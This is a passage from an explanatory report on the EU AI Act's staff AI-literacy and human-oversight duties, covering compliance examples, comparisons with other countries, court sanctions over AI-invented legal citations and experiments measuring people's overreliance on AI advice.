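Its list of what Article 4 does not require may be more useful to a small firm that is being offered expensive courses. Besides having no particular level of literacy to guarantee, an organisation does not have to:

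- use formalised or standardised training
- obtain certification, external or otherwise
- appoint an AI officer
- submit its measures to regular advance checks by an authority.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority takes a similar approach. SAIG dates the authority's first guidance, "Getting started with AI literacy", to March 2025 and a second document, "Building further on AI literacy", to 27 October 2025. The second sets out a four-step plan: identify, set objectives, implement and evaluate. Both documents predate the amendment, but an organisation that follows the steps would easily meet the softer duty.

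On the first step, RTR warns that updates to standard office software often introduce AI functions, so a company may be using AI without the responsible people knowing. It recommends a systematic review of installed software, starting from records the company already keeps for IT security or data protection. RTR accepts both voluntary and mandatory training.

### The Commission's collection of practices

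Employers can see what others do in the Commission's repository, which holds more than 40 initiatives from companies and the public sector. The Commission gathered them in two surveys. The first, from December 2024 to February 2025, went to organisations that had signed the AI Pact, a set of voluntary pledges to prepare for the Act. The second was open to any interested organisation from April to June 2025. According to Interface, the entries include measures for developers, administrators and legal staff.

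The collection is weak evidence of what organisations typically do. Firms that sign voluntary pledges and answer surveys about their training are probably keener than most, and the first of them replied in the weeks around the start of the duty. The collection also doesn't show what works, because the Commission checks contributions only against minimum criteria of transparency and reliability. An organisation can therefore have its course listed without testing whether staff later caught more of the AI's mistakes, the result that would matter most to another employer.

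### A worked example: an insurer with 200 employees

Interface has proposed a way of turning the general advice into a plan. Its August 2026 brief sorts people into three tiers by how they interact with AI and how serious the consequences are. The tiers are cumulative, so people on a higher one also receive the training for those below:

- **L0** is general awareness for staff, contractors and service providers, including which systems the organisation uses and whom to tell about problems.
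- **L1** is for people whose role requires them to use an AI system. Besides checking its output, they need to know its limits and typical failures.
- **L2** is for people who operate or oversee a high-risk system. Besides overriding it when needed, they need to recognise malfunction and bias.

An imaginary German insurer with 200 employees has a general chatbot for drafting text and a tool that scores job applicants' CVs. Fifteen self-employed loss adjusters assess damage to customers' property for the insurer and write their reports with its chatbot. One recruiter from an agency uses the CV tool.

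Chatbot use belongs on L1 when it is integral to somebody's job and on L0 when it is incidental. Interface puts both buying and using recruitment screening tools on L2, so the manager who bought the CV tool is on L2 with the recruiters, even if he never opens it. Seniority does not affect the level, so the most junior recruiter is on L2 while a chief executive who occasionally asks the chatbot to shorten a speech is on L0.

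The insurer could divide people up as follows. The tiers and types of record are Interface's, and the rest is illustration.

| People | Tier | Training | Records | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 employees who use the chatbot rarely or not at all | L0 | A short session on invented facts, bias, confidential data and whom to tell about problems | Date, content and who attended | They use AI incidentally, and nothing they draft with it goes to customers |
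| 120 claims and customer-service employees | L1 | L0, plus practice in checking draft letters against the policy wording | System-specific training record for each person | They write to people who have suffered a loss, and the chatbot may invent policy terms |
| 15 loss adjusters (contractors) | L1 | L0, plus practice in checking draft reports against photographs and site notes | The same, from the insurer or the adjuster | They know buildings well but may not know the chatbot, and their reports affect payments |
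| 7 human-resources employees, the manager who bought the CV tool and the agency recruiter | L2 | L0 and L1, plus the tool's known errors, signs of bias, and practice in overriding scores | Competence assessment and a document naming who oversees the tool | A wrong score can cost an applicant a job, and the applicant cannot see it |

For L1, the insurer could give each clerk ten draft letters, three of which contain an invented exclusion, and ask her to find them with the policy at hand. For L2, it could show recruiters a set of applications, some with deliberately wrong scores, and see which scores they override. Interface wants the L2 assessment and the assignment of oversight reviewed at least once a year and whenever the system changes. An update to the CV tool in March would require a new review then, even if the last one was in January.

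The insurer would also have two supervisors. BaFin would oversee the chatbot when claims staff use it in the insurance business. The Bundesnetzagentur would oversee the CV tool, because it has no direct connection with a regulated financial activity. The insurer could use one set of records for both supervisors if it shows which system each person was trained to use.

Some people are harder to assign to a tier. A head of department who picks interviewees from the tool's shortlist neither operates the tool nor oversees it, so a strict reading would put her on a lower tier. But she may reject a strong applicant because of a low score, so the insurer would do well to train her in what she can and cannot infer from the scores, whichever tier it assigns her to.

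This plan goes further than Article 4 requires, particularly in its competence assessment, which is Interface's idea. A smaller programme could also comply if the insurer had sensible reasons for it. The written reasons are probably the most valuable part of the paperwork, because the Bundesnetzagentur wants an employer's choices to be plausible and understandable, and an attendance list doesn't show why the employer made them.

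### How many organisations train their staff

The available surveys do not show how many employers comply. The nearest figure comes from a survey of people in eleven Member States by Cedefop, the EU agency for vocational training. The software vendor Scilife reports that only 15% of them had done any education or training to build their AI skills in the previous year. This figure does not measure how many employers offered training, and it would miss employers who met the duty with written guidelines.

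In the World Economic Forum's 2025 employer survey, which Interface cites, 77% of firms planned to retrain or further train employees to work alongside AI. Those firms may not have carried out their plans, and they may have had productivity in mind more than detecting errors. Interface observes that corporate training often prioritises productivity and tool use, whereas responsible use also requires people to understand limits, failures and possible harm.

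The number of employers that use AI, and so have the duty, is growing quickly. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of enterprises with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Among large enterprises the share was 55%. The overall share ranged from 42% in Denmark to 5.2% in Romania, according to the same Interface brief. The figures exclude firms with fewer than ten employees, such as the bakery with its advertising chatbot. These firms have the same duty but usually no training department.

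### Records without learning

Suppose a clerk at the insurer opens an online module, lets the video run while she answers emails, and then asks the firm's chatbot for the answers to the quiz. The system records a pass. Her file now shows the type of training, its content, its date and that she took part.

Regulators recommend keeping roughly these details. RTR suggests noting in each employee's personnel file the type and provider of the training, its content and objectives, the date and any repetition. The Bundesnetzagentur's list is similar. It separately advises organisations to evaluate whether measures met their objectives. That evaluation could show that the clerk's pass was worthless, but it also takes the most effort.

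The law gives employers little reason to make that effort. Under a duty of means, an employer can prove compliance by showing that it took a suitable measure, and the Bundesnetzagentur recommends keeping good records for this purpose. An honest test might even create a legal risk that the insurer would avoid by not testing. If it finds that half its clerks miss the invented exclusions and does nothing, a customer's lawyer can later use the result to show that the insurer knew its training had failed.

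It is better to test and then act on the result, because a failed test followed by better training is good evidence of a serious effort. The employer also learns something it needs to know for its own purposes. But an employer that only wants to satisfy a regulator at the lowest cost can buy a training module and keep a record of who completed it.

### Why Interface wants measurement before certificates

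If an independent body tested people and certified the results, employers could compare courses, workers could take their qualification to a new job, and small firms would not have to judge vendors' sales claims themselves. Interface describes a step in this direction in Britain, where people who complete short courses assessed against an official skills benchmark can earn a government-backed digital badge.

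Interface nevertheless recommends against introducing a certificate for AI literacy yet. A certificate is useful only if the test behind it is sound, and the brief cites a 2024 systematic review by Lintner that found gaps in the existing tests. The validated ones were built for students and the general population, few had been checked beyond basic validity, and none had been checked across cultures. A score on a test for students may be a poor guide to whether an insurance claims clerk can spot a policy exclusion that an AI system has made up. Interface warns that certification at this stage could become a box-ticking exercise and encourage untested courses.

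Its alternative is to agree on core content for each tier, develop assessments that measure changes in knowledge and judgement across roles, sectors and countries, and consider certificates afterwards. The main drawback is delay, because validating the assessments takes time. AI systems will change in the meantime, and vendors will keep selling their own certificates whether or not an official one exists. Even so, an official certificate based on a poor test would probably do more damage than a vendor's, because employers would have more reason to trust it and less reason to check for themselves.

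Validation also has to check whether scores predict performance at work. A high score is useful to the insurer only if it predicts that a clerk will catch the false exclusion in a real letter when she is busy, and that she will not start rejecting correct drafts.

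## Training duties for particular roles, professions and countries

Article 4 covers everyone who uses AI for an organisation, but it does not specify what each person must end up knowing. Other rules attach a requirement to a role, so the employer has to judge whether a particular person is fit to hold it, as when a hospital lets only a qualified anaesthetist put patients to sleep.

Article 26(2) of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as the necessary support. The Act defines none of these terms, and Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, but the wording still rules out some arrangements. The Act lists competence separately from training, so a course certificate is not enough to show that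 someone can do the job. A recruiter who needs a director's permission to override the system's score lacks authority, and one who must review 300 applications in an afternoon probably lacks support.

An insurer that trains its recruiters properly complies with Article 4 even if one of them learns nothing. If it then puts that recruiter in charge of its CV-scoring tool, it probably breaches Article 26(2), because that article concerns who holds the oversight role. Article 26(2) is therefore closer to a duty of result than Article 4 is, although the required result is a suitable overseer, not a correct decision. An employer does not breach it merely because a competent recruiter carelessly approves a wrong score.

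The choice of overseer also affects whether the employer can meet its other duties. Under Article 26(5), a deployer must monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authority and suspend use. It can do this only if somebody recognises the signs that the system may be causing such a risk.

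Article 26 applies only to high-risk AI systems. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) reports a Commission estimate that these make up 5–15% of the systems on the EU market. For staff who use the other systems, Article 4 is the Act's only training duty.

### What providers must do about automation bias

Article 14 places a matching duty on the provider of a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Under Article 14(4)(b), they must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias.

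Laux and Ruschemeier, two legal scholars, believe the AI Act's provision on automation bias is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act names no other cognitive bias, although overseers are probably subject to others. They also argue that the way the Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers does not match what causes automation bias.

The provider can build a measure into the system or identify one for the deployer to carry out. For example, the provider of a CV-scoring tool might display a reminder beside each score, or write in the instructions that recruiters should judge each application themselves before looking at its score. A recruiter may stop noticing the reminder within a week, whereas the instruction changes the order in which she works if her employer enforces it. Article 14 requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could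 argue that either measure was enough.

The larger weakness is that the law requires only awareness. A recruiter may know that people tend to follow scores and still follow the score they are given. An earlier European Parliament opinion, which Laux and Ruschemeier quote, went further by calling for safety by design and for human oversight based on appropriate training, in order to "overcome" automation bias.

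Enforcement will also be difficult. When a recruiter agrees with a tool's low score for a candidate, she may have deferred to the tool or reached the same view herself. To show that automation bias misled her, an authority would need to know the right decision, and Laux and Ruschemeier note that this will be difficult or impossible to establish for many oversight decisions. They suggest that the technical standards for high-risk systems should refer to current research on automation bias, which would make the requirement to "remain aware" of it somewhat more specific.

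The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this double check in policing, migration, border control and asylum on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

### What applies until December 2027

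Neither article applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The amending regulation, which took effect six days before then, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council of the EU attributed the delay to late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

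The law firm Steptoe says the amendment did not suspend duties that already applied, such as the bans on certain practices and the rules for general-purpose models. Most of the transparency rules also began to apply in August 2026. So a bank that scores loan applicants with AI must already avoid banned manipulation and support its credit analysts' AI literacy. But until December 2027, the AI Act does not require the bank to put a competent person in charge of the scoring system or to give that person the power to overrule it.

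In the meantime, regulators therefore have to rely on Article 4 more than the legislators of 2024 intended, even though it is now weaker than the version they passed. The regulator cannot hold the bank to a "sufficient" level of literacy or to a competence requirement.

Some deployers may avoid Article 26 for much longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption applies to a type and model of system, including copies sold later. If a provider sold the first copy of a CV-scoring tool in 2026 and never significantly changes the design, an employer that buys another copy in 2029 may also be exempt from the competence duty. Software changes often, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on which updates count as significant. Systems intended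 for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, but private deployers have no such deadline.

### Is the EU alone?

Interface calls the EU the first jurisdiction with a binding, economy-wide literacy duty, and later in the same brief calls it the only region with binding AI literacy duties. The later claim is too broad, because Interface also acknowledges that other jurisdictions have training requirements for particular sectors, and at least two American rules oblige public bodies to train staff in AI.

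The federal rule is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It requires agencies to ensure that the people who operate "high-impact" AI have adequate training. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects somebody's rights or safety. An official who uses AI to decide benefit claims would probably need training, while a colleague who uses a chatbot to tidy her emails would not. Like Article 26(2), the memorandum ties the requirement to a role, but it gave agencies about a year to comply, so it took effect well before the EU's version will.

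Texas House Bill 3512, in force since September 2025, requires annual AI training for state and local government employees who use a computer for at least a quarter of their duties. Because the requirement depends on computer use rather than AI use, a records clerk who has never used a chatbot must take the course, while a road inspector who occasionally asks one for advice on his phone may not have to. The rule is easy to administer and audit, but it does little to target training where mistakes would do harm.

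South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, resembles the EU's law in covering much of the private sector, but its duties fall on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services built on it. Those that offer high-impact AI must arrange human supervision. A company whose employees only use another company's chatbot at work is a user under the Korean law and has no general duty to train them.

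| Rule or programme | Who has a duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 4 | All providers and deployers | Take measures to support the AI literacy of staff and others who use AI for them |
| EU, Article 26(2), from December 2027 or August 2028 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to competent, trained people with authority and support |
| United States, M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Ensure adequate training for operators of high-impact AI |
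| Texas, House Bill 3512 | State and local government | Have employees who regularly use computers take annual AI training |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Businesses offering high-impact AI | Arrange human supervision |
| China, 2025 education policy | Schools | Teach AI at primary and secondary level |
| United Kingdom, skills programme | No employer | Nothing, since courses are voluntary |

This comparison is consistent with the narrower claim that only the EU imposes AI literacy duties on employers across the whole economy. It does not prove the claim, because Interface describes only the United States, Britain and China in any detail, and another country could have such a law.

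Voluntary programmes can still be large. The British government, working with companies including Google, Microsoft and IBM, aims to train 10 million workers by 2030, a target it raised in January 2026 from 7.5 million. Employers do not have to take part. A US executive order promotes AI literacy through schools, teacher training and apprenticeships, also without requiring employers to take part. The risk management framework from NIST, the American standards agency, calls for personnel to receive risk training relevant to their duties, but following it is voluntary. China's rule is compulsory but applies to schools. Beijing alone enrolled about 1.8 million pupils, according to Interface.

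Ranking these countries by how binding their rules are would be misleading, because a British clerk who takes a good voluntary course may learn more than a German one whose employer meets its legal duty with a short email. The legal duty matters most for people whose employers would otherwise provide no training, and no country has published figures on how many such people the duty has reached.

### Lawyers as a test case

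Long before chatbots existed, lawyers had stricter duties than any AI literacy law imposes. American lawyers must be competent and check what they file. In Delaware's Court of Chancery, for example, a lawyer's signature certifies that, to the best of her knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, existing law supports her arguments or she has a proper case for changing it. A court can punish her personally for not making that inquiry. If a legal duty were enough to make people check AI output, invented citations in lawyers' filings should be rare.

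Courts keep finding AI hallucinations. Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, grew from 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 to 2,184 on 10 October. That is about five cases a day, roughly the same rate as in the months before.

Some of the cases in the database involve people who represented themselves, not lawyers. In May 2023, for example, a court in Western Australia dismissed the appeal of a man who had cited authorities that did not exist. Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court has found or implied that somebody relied on invented material. The growth also reflects when he found the cases, which may be some time after the courts decided them.

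Lack of warning no longer explains why lawyers file court documents containing AI errors. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, after they had cited at least six decisions invented by ChatGPT and then submitted "copies" that ChatGPT had also generated. The case became famous in the profession. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) described a judge who wrote that ignorance of the risks was "no longer an excuse". He fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice. The course is a sensible remedy if the lawyer erred because he did not know enough.

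A case at Richards, Layton & Finger, a law firm in Wilmington, Delaware, is harder to explain that way. In January 2026, one of its lawyers, Richard Rollo, filed a brief that he had revised with a generative AI tool. The other side told the court that the brief contained invented quotations and legal propositions. Rollo filed a corrected version a day later, but the judge, Lori Will, explained in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026) that he had removed quotation marks and left the false descriptions of the law in place. The corrected brief still cited a 2002 decision for a principle about the financial interests of company fiduciaries. That decision is real, but it concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit and does not contain the principle.

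Rollo at first attributed the failure to a paralegal's review. Will replied that lawyers cannot delegate their duty of reasonable inquiry to a paralegal, much less to an AI program. In July she ordered the firm to describe its AI policies, how it had communicated them and what training it provided.

According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the firm's July 2025 policy called for an experienced lawyer to check whatever an AI tool produced, and over 200 staff had taken its AI ethics course before Rollo filed the brief. Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of the tool he used. He asked a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check the citations, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself.

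On 13 November 2026 the court ordered him to pay $2,500. It did not send him on a course, because he had already completed several and led training at the firm. The firm received no penalty. Delaware's rules normally make a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations, but Brinsa reports that Will treated the firm's policy and training as exceptional circumstances.

The training protected the firm but did not keep errors out of the brief. This is defensible because a firm that makes a serious effort deserves better treatment than one that makes none. Article 4, as a duty of means, works in much the same way.

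The missing step was also easy to describe. Somebody had to open the cited decisions and compare them with the brief. Involving several people may have made this less likely, since each could assume that another had done it. In a separate federal case in Delaware, three lawyers broke professional rules over a brief containing AI-invented authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, and spared the local lawyer, who said he had received the filing at the last minute but accepted responsibility for its errors.

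Some courts now explicitly require filers to check their citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* describes a change to one American state's court rules under which filings must verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". This adds little to the underlying duty, but it prompts the person signing to check those specific points. The same article cites research from 2025 in which specialised legal research tools, which retrieve documents before answering, hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Newer tools may do better, but lawyers still need to read a case to check that it supports their argument, rather than rely on a second AI system to tell them.

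The lawyers' record shows that a duty, a policy and training can all be in place while nobody checks the citations. It cannot show how many errors these measures prevented, because Charlotin's database does not include invented cases that were removed before filing. Any of the 200 trained employees in Wilmington may have caught one. Lawyers may even have become more careful while the database steadily grew, if their use of AI grew faster than the number of recorded cases. To find out whether training prevents errors, researchers would have to check a random sample of AI-assisted filings from firms with and without training, and allow for the possibility that firms that train their staff were already more careful.

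## How overreliance is measured

Researchers can avoid comparing careful firms with careless ones by running an experiment. They randomly assign people to training or no training, give everyone AI advice and record who follows it. They know which advice is wrong because they selected it.

Each decision then falls into one of four cells:

| | User accepts the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
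| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong advice that users accept, and the underreliance rate is the share of right advice that they reject. Suppose a chatbot drafts 100 letters for an insurance clerk, and ten of them contain an invented policy term. She sends four of those ten and rewrites nine of the 90 sound letters. Her overreliance rate is 40% and her underreliance rate is 10%. Only four of her 100 letters go out with an invented term, so her employer needs to know how often the tool is wrong to judge what a rate of 40% means in practice.

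### Why relying less is not enough

A clerk who rewrote all 100 of a chatbot's letters would have an overreliance rate of zero, but the chatbot would have saved her no work. Researchers therefore also need to measure how often people reject correct output, so that they can tell a useful course from one that only makes people afraid to rely on AI.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on the subject. Thirteen reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance, although others used related measures that cover both mistakes. Eight reported how often users agreed with the AI, which does not show whether they were right to agree. The most common measure, used in 16 experiments, was the accuracy of the final decisions. This can also mislead, because people who accept everything a very accurate system suggests will score well without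 judging any of it.

### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

Users of AI can change in two ways. They can become better at telling right output from wrong, which is called discrimination, or they can change how readily they accept any output, which is called their acceptance threshold. Users who only become less willing to accept output will reject more wrong answers but also more right ones. They need better discrimination to reject more wrong answers without also rejecting more right ones.

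Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it for studying how well people detect a system's errors, and Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied it to the acceptance of AI advice. The formulas are:

- d' = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

H is the share of correct advice that the user accepts, which equals 100% minus the underreliance rate. F is the share of wrong advice that the user accepts, which is the overreliance rate. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1.

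The theory assumes that users find some advice more convincing than other advice, and accept whatever exceeds their personal cut-off. Right advice is more convincing on average, but some wrong advice is more convincing than some right advice. Discrimination, d', is the distance between how convincing right and wrong advice are on average. Someone who accepts 84% of right advice and 16% of wrong advice has a d' of about 2, while someone who accepts both equally often has a d' of 0. The acceptance threshold, c, is the position of the cut-off, which is negative for people who tend to accept advice and positive for people who tend to reject it.

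### The Estonian experiment

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested whether a short text about ChatGPT would make pupils better at judging its answers. Ten of the 72 Estonian schools they invited took part, and they analysed the results of 36 pupils aged 18 or 19. To hide the study's purpose, they told the pupils it was about motivation.

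All the pupils read an introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. Nineteen of them, chosen at random, also read about how it predicts text, its limits and risks, and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real mistakes. On average, these 19 pupils read for 4.3 minutes and the other 17 for 0.9 minutes.

Every pupil then received eight puzzles from a mathematics competition for younger children, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution. Four solutions were right and four were wrong. For each puzzle, pupils could use ChatGPT's answer or choose their own from four options, with no time limit.

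Puppart and Aru picked wrong solutions that looked trustworthy at first but contained an error a critical reader could find. In one, ChatGPT calculated that an object weighed minus 200 grams. Nineteen of the 36 pupils accepted this answer.

In the table below, the counts follow from the published percentages, and the last four rows are calculated from the group averages.

| | With the full text (19 pupils) | Introduction only (17 pupils) |
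|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted (overreliance) | 37 of 76 (48.7%) | 38 of 68 (55.9%) |
| Right advice rejected (underreliance) | 28 of 76 (36.8%) | 13 of 68 (19.1%) |
| Discrimination, d' | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Acceptance threshold, c | −0.15 | −0.51 |
| Wrong accept-or-reject decisions, AI right 50% of the time | 43% | 38% |
| Wrong accept-or-reject decisions, AI right 90% of the time | 38% | 23% |

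For the pupils who read the full text, H is 63.2% and F is 48.7%. Their z values are 0.34 and −0.03, so d' is 0.37 and c is −0.15. For the other group, d' is 0.73 and c is −0.51.

The drop in overreliance was not statistically significant, so it could easily have been due to chance, but the rise in underreliance was significant. On these figures, the readers became warier of the AI but no better at judging when to rely on it. A study that measured only overreliance would have found a small, inconclusive improvement and missed the clearer, harmful effect.

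Puppart and Aru doubted that the text had caused a general aversion to ChatGPT, because aversion should have reduced overreliance as well. A rough calculation with the formulas gives about 42% overreliance and 30% underreliance if the text raised the pupils' caution by the observed amount but left their discrimination unchanged. Both actual figures were about seven percentage points higher, a gap that chance could explain in so small a group. General aversion therefore remains a plausible explanation.

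The pupils also usually failed to find the right answer after rejecting wrong advice, solving the puzzle correctly in only 22 of 69 cases. Similarly, a clerk who deletes a policy term the AI invented but replaces it with her own mistake still gives the customer wrong information.

### When the AI is usually right

Half of ChatGPT's answers in the experiment were wrong, a far higher error rate than most people would tolerate in a tool at work. If the AI were right 90% of the time and the pupils behaved as before, those who read the full text would wrongly accept or reject its answers in about 38% of cases (0.9 × 36.8% + 0.1 × 48.7%), and the comparison group in about 23%. The full text would reduce wrong decisions only if the AI were right less than about 29% of the time.

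If 90% of the advice is right, someone who blindly accepted all of it would be wrong in only 10% of cases, fewer than either group. That doesn't make blind acceptance a good policy, because accepting wrong advice can do far more harm than rejecting right advice. Rewriting a sound letter may take a clerk ten minutes, while an invented exclusion may cost a customer the money for a new roof. At the same accuracy, the full text would lead to about 16 more rejections of right advice per 100 decisions and 0.7 fewer acceptances of wrong advice. The text would be worth having if accepting wrong advice were more than about 22 times as harmful as rejecting right advice, which could well be the case for a law firm facing sanctions over a false citation.

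The best threshold therefore depends on the stakes and on how the AI compares with the user. In one dataset that Berger and colleagues analysed, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. The AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, so people would have done better by accepting more of its advice. A course that teaches users to be equally suspicious of every tool will be wrong for some tools.

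The 90% calculation assumes that the pupils would not adapt, but they would probably notice that ChatGPT was usually right and accept more of its answers. This would reduce underreliance but might increase overreliance.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

With 36 pupils, the estimates are very imprecise. The data are compatible with anything from a 27-point drop in overreliance to a 13-point rise, and the increase in underreliance could be anywhere from 2 to 33 points. Puppart and Aru report a p-value of .236 for overreliance, which matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test, which they used for underreliance, would give about .47, which is even weaker evidence of a benefit.

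Puppart and Aru did not calculate d' or c. Calculating them from group averages is a shortcut that tends to understate discrimination when people in a group have very different thresholds. Even if we treat all 288 decisions as independent, which they were not, the fall in d' is only about 1.2 times its standard error, so it may well be chance. The shift in c is about 2.3 times its standard error. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that the text made pupils more cautious, but little evidence that it damaged their judgement.

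Two features of the design make the comparison harder to interpret. The researchers excluded five pupils from the intervention group for reading the text in under 30 seconds, which may have left the more conscientious readers in that group. The comparison group had read only about ChatGPT's strengths, which may have made those pupils more accepting than if they had read nothing.

The researchers also did not ask pupils for their own answers before showing them ChatGPT's. A pupil who would have made the same mistake alone therefore counts as overreliant, as does one who gave up the right answer because of ChatGPT. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance cannot be inferred when a user's first answer already matches the AI's, so its measures cover only cases where the two differ and record whether the user switches.

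Counting this way can give very different results. Berger and colleagues applied this method to ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, including skin cancer diagnoses and judgements of news headlines. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they adopted its answer in only 34% of cases. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer in 80%. Those averages correspond to a d' of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. These people therefore told right AI answers from wrong ones about as poorly as the Estonian pupils did, but they trusted the AI too little, whereas the pupils trusted it too much. The tasks were different, but part of the contrast comes from leaving out every case in which the person already agreed with the AI.

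### Why asking people about their AI literacy is a poor substitute

A questionnaire is much cheaper than an experiment. Puppart and Aru also used one, and the pupils who had read the full text reported learning more than the others did about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely. An employer relying on such a questionnaire would have considered the text a success.

Questionnaires can also miss improvements. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a workshop had a clearer effect on how students used a language model than on how they rated themselves. Those self-ratings predicted neither their behaviour nor their results.

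*Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (Pitts, Rani and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of measure. Fifty students on computing-related courses solved 14 programming problems with advice from a chatbot, which was wrong on six of them. The students' self-rated AI literacy had no significant correlation with overreliance or underreliance, though a sample this small could have missed a weak one.

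Self-rated programming knowledge predicted reliance better. Students who rated themselves higher rejected correct advice less often, though they accepted wrong advice about as often as the others. Knowing the subject may therefore matter more than knowing about AI, as with the experienced lawyer who spots a mistake about contract law. The students who overrelied most also tended to trust the chatbot more afterwards and be more satisfied with it, so user satisfaction is not evidence that a tool is safe.

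People with high self-rated AI literacy may also be too sure of their results. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. They scored about three points higher than an earlier group without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four points. Those who rated their technical knowledge of AI higher were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. A second study with 452 people, which offered money for accurate self-assessment, found the same pattern.

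In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, concludes that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". "Brings" overstates the finding, because the study measured literacy by self-report, and people who generally think well of their abilities may have rated both their AI knowledge and their scores highly. The study also didn't teach anyone AI literacy, so it can't show that teaching it makes people overconfident. It does give employers a good reason not to exempt self-described AI experts from the checking exercises.

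Few ready-made alternatives exist for the workplace, which was one of Interface's reasons for opposing a certificate. *A systematic review of AI literacy scales* (Lintner, 2024) found 16 scales, of which 13 relied on self-report and three tested knowledge with formats such as multiple-choice questions. None was built specifically for employees, though Lintner thought one of the knowledge tests would arguably suit professionals who encounter AI. *Explicating AI literacy of employees at digital workplaces*, by Cetindamar, Kitto and colleagues, also noted that few studies had investigated employees' AI literacy. Researchers have begun to fill this gap. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Literacy* (2025), for instance, presents a scale and relates it to job performance. But an employer that wants to know whether its staff catch errors still has to watch them work with AI output.

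### What a test of workplace training must record

The imaginary German insurer's exercise, with three invented exclusions among ten draft letters, also needs to score whether clerks leave correct text alone. If the insurer counts only the inventions they find, a clerk who flags all ten letters gets full marks. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, recommend placing true but surprising statements beside the errors and checking that people leave them alone. They work for an institute developing a commercial test of AI skills and have so far tried their method mainly on simulated candidates, but this advice follows directly from the four-cell table. The insurer should include some genuine exclusions that look odd and record, for every letter, whether the draft was right, what the clerk did with it and whether her final version was correct.

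Ten letters are too few to judge one clerk. If she accepts all seven sound letters and rejects all three bad ones, H is 100% and F is 0%, and z is infinite for both. The usual correction, which Peh and colleagues also use, adds half a case to each count and one to each total. Her d' is then about 2.7, but it falls to about 1.9 if she accepts one bad letter. People's performance also varies a lot between tasks, so the insurer needs many letters of different kinds, or should draw conclusions only about groups of clerks.

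For some letters, the insurer should record the clerk's own decision on the claim before she sees the AI's draft, to find out whether the draft changes her mind. But committing to an answer first may make her more careful than usual, so other letters should arrive with the draft already written, as they do in her normal work.

The insurer needs to know whether a clerk looks for errors when nobody has told her to, and a clerk who knows she is taking a test will look for them. It could mix test letters into her normal workload some weeks after the course, intercept them before they reach a customer, and record how long she spends on each. The errors should be about as rare as in real drafts, so a realistic test takes a long time. If the chatbot invents a term in one letter out of 20, 100 letters will contain only about five invented terms.

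The record must also show which software the clerk used to check the letters. In trials by Peh and colleagues, a commercial language model corrected every error in a draft in all 15 runs when it also had the source document. A clerk who pastes the letter and the policy into such a model could get full marks without using any judgement. Her employer may accept this way of working, but should not credit the course with the result.

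Finally, the insurer needs a comparison group. It could train a randomly chosen half of its clerks a month before the rest and test everyone in between. It should keep clerks who skipped the course or let the video run unwatched in their assigned group's results, because some staff will do the same with any course it offers.

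## Whether training reduces overreliance

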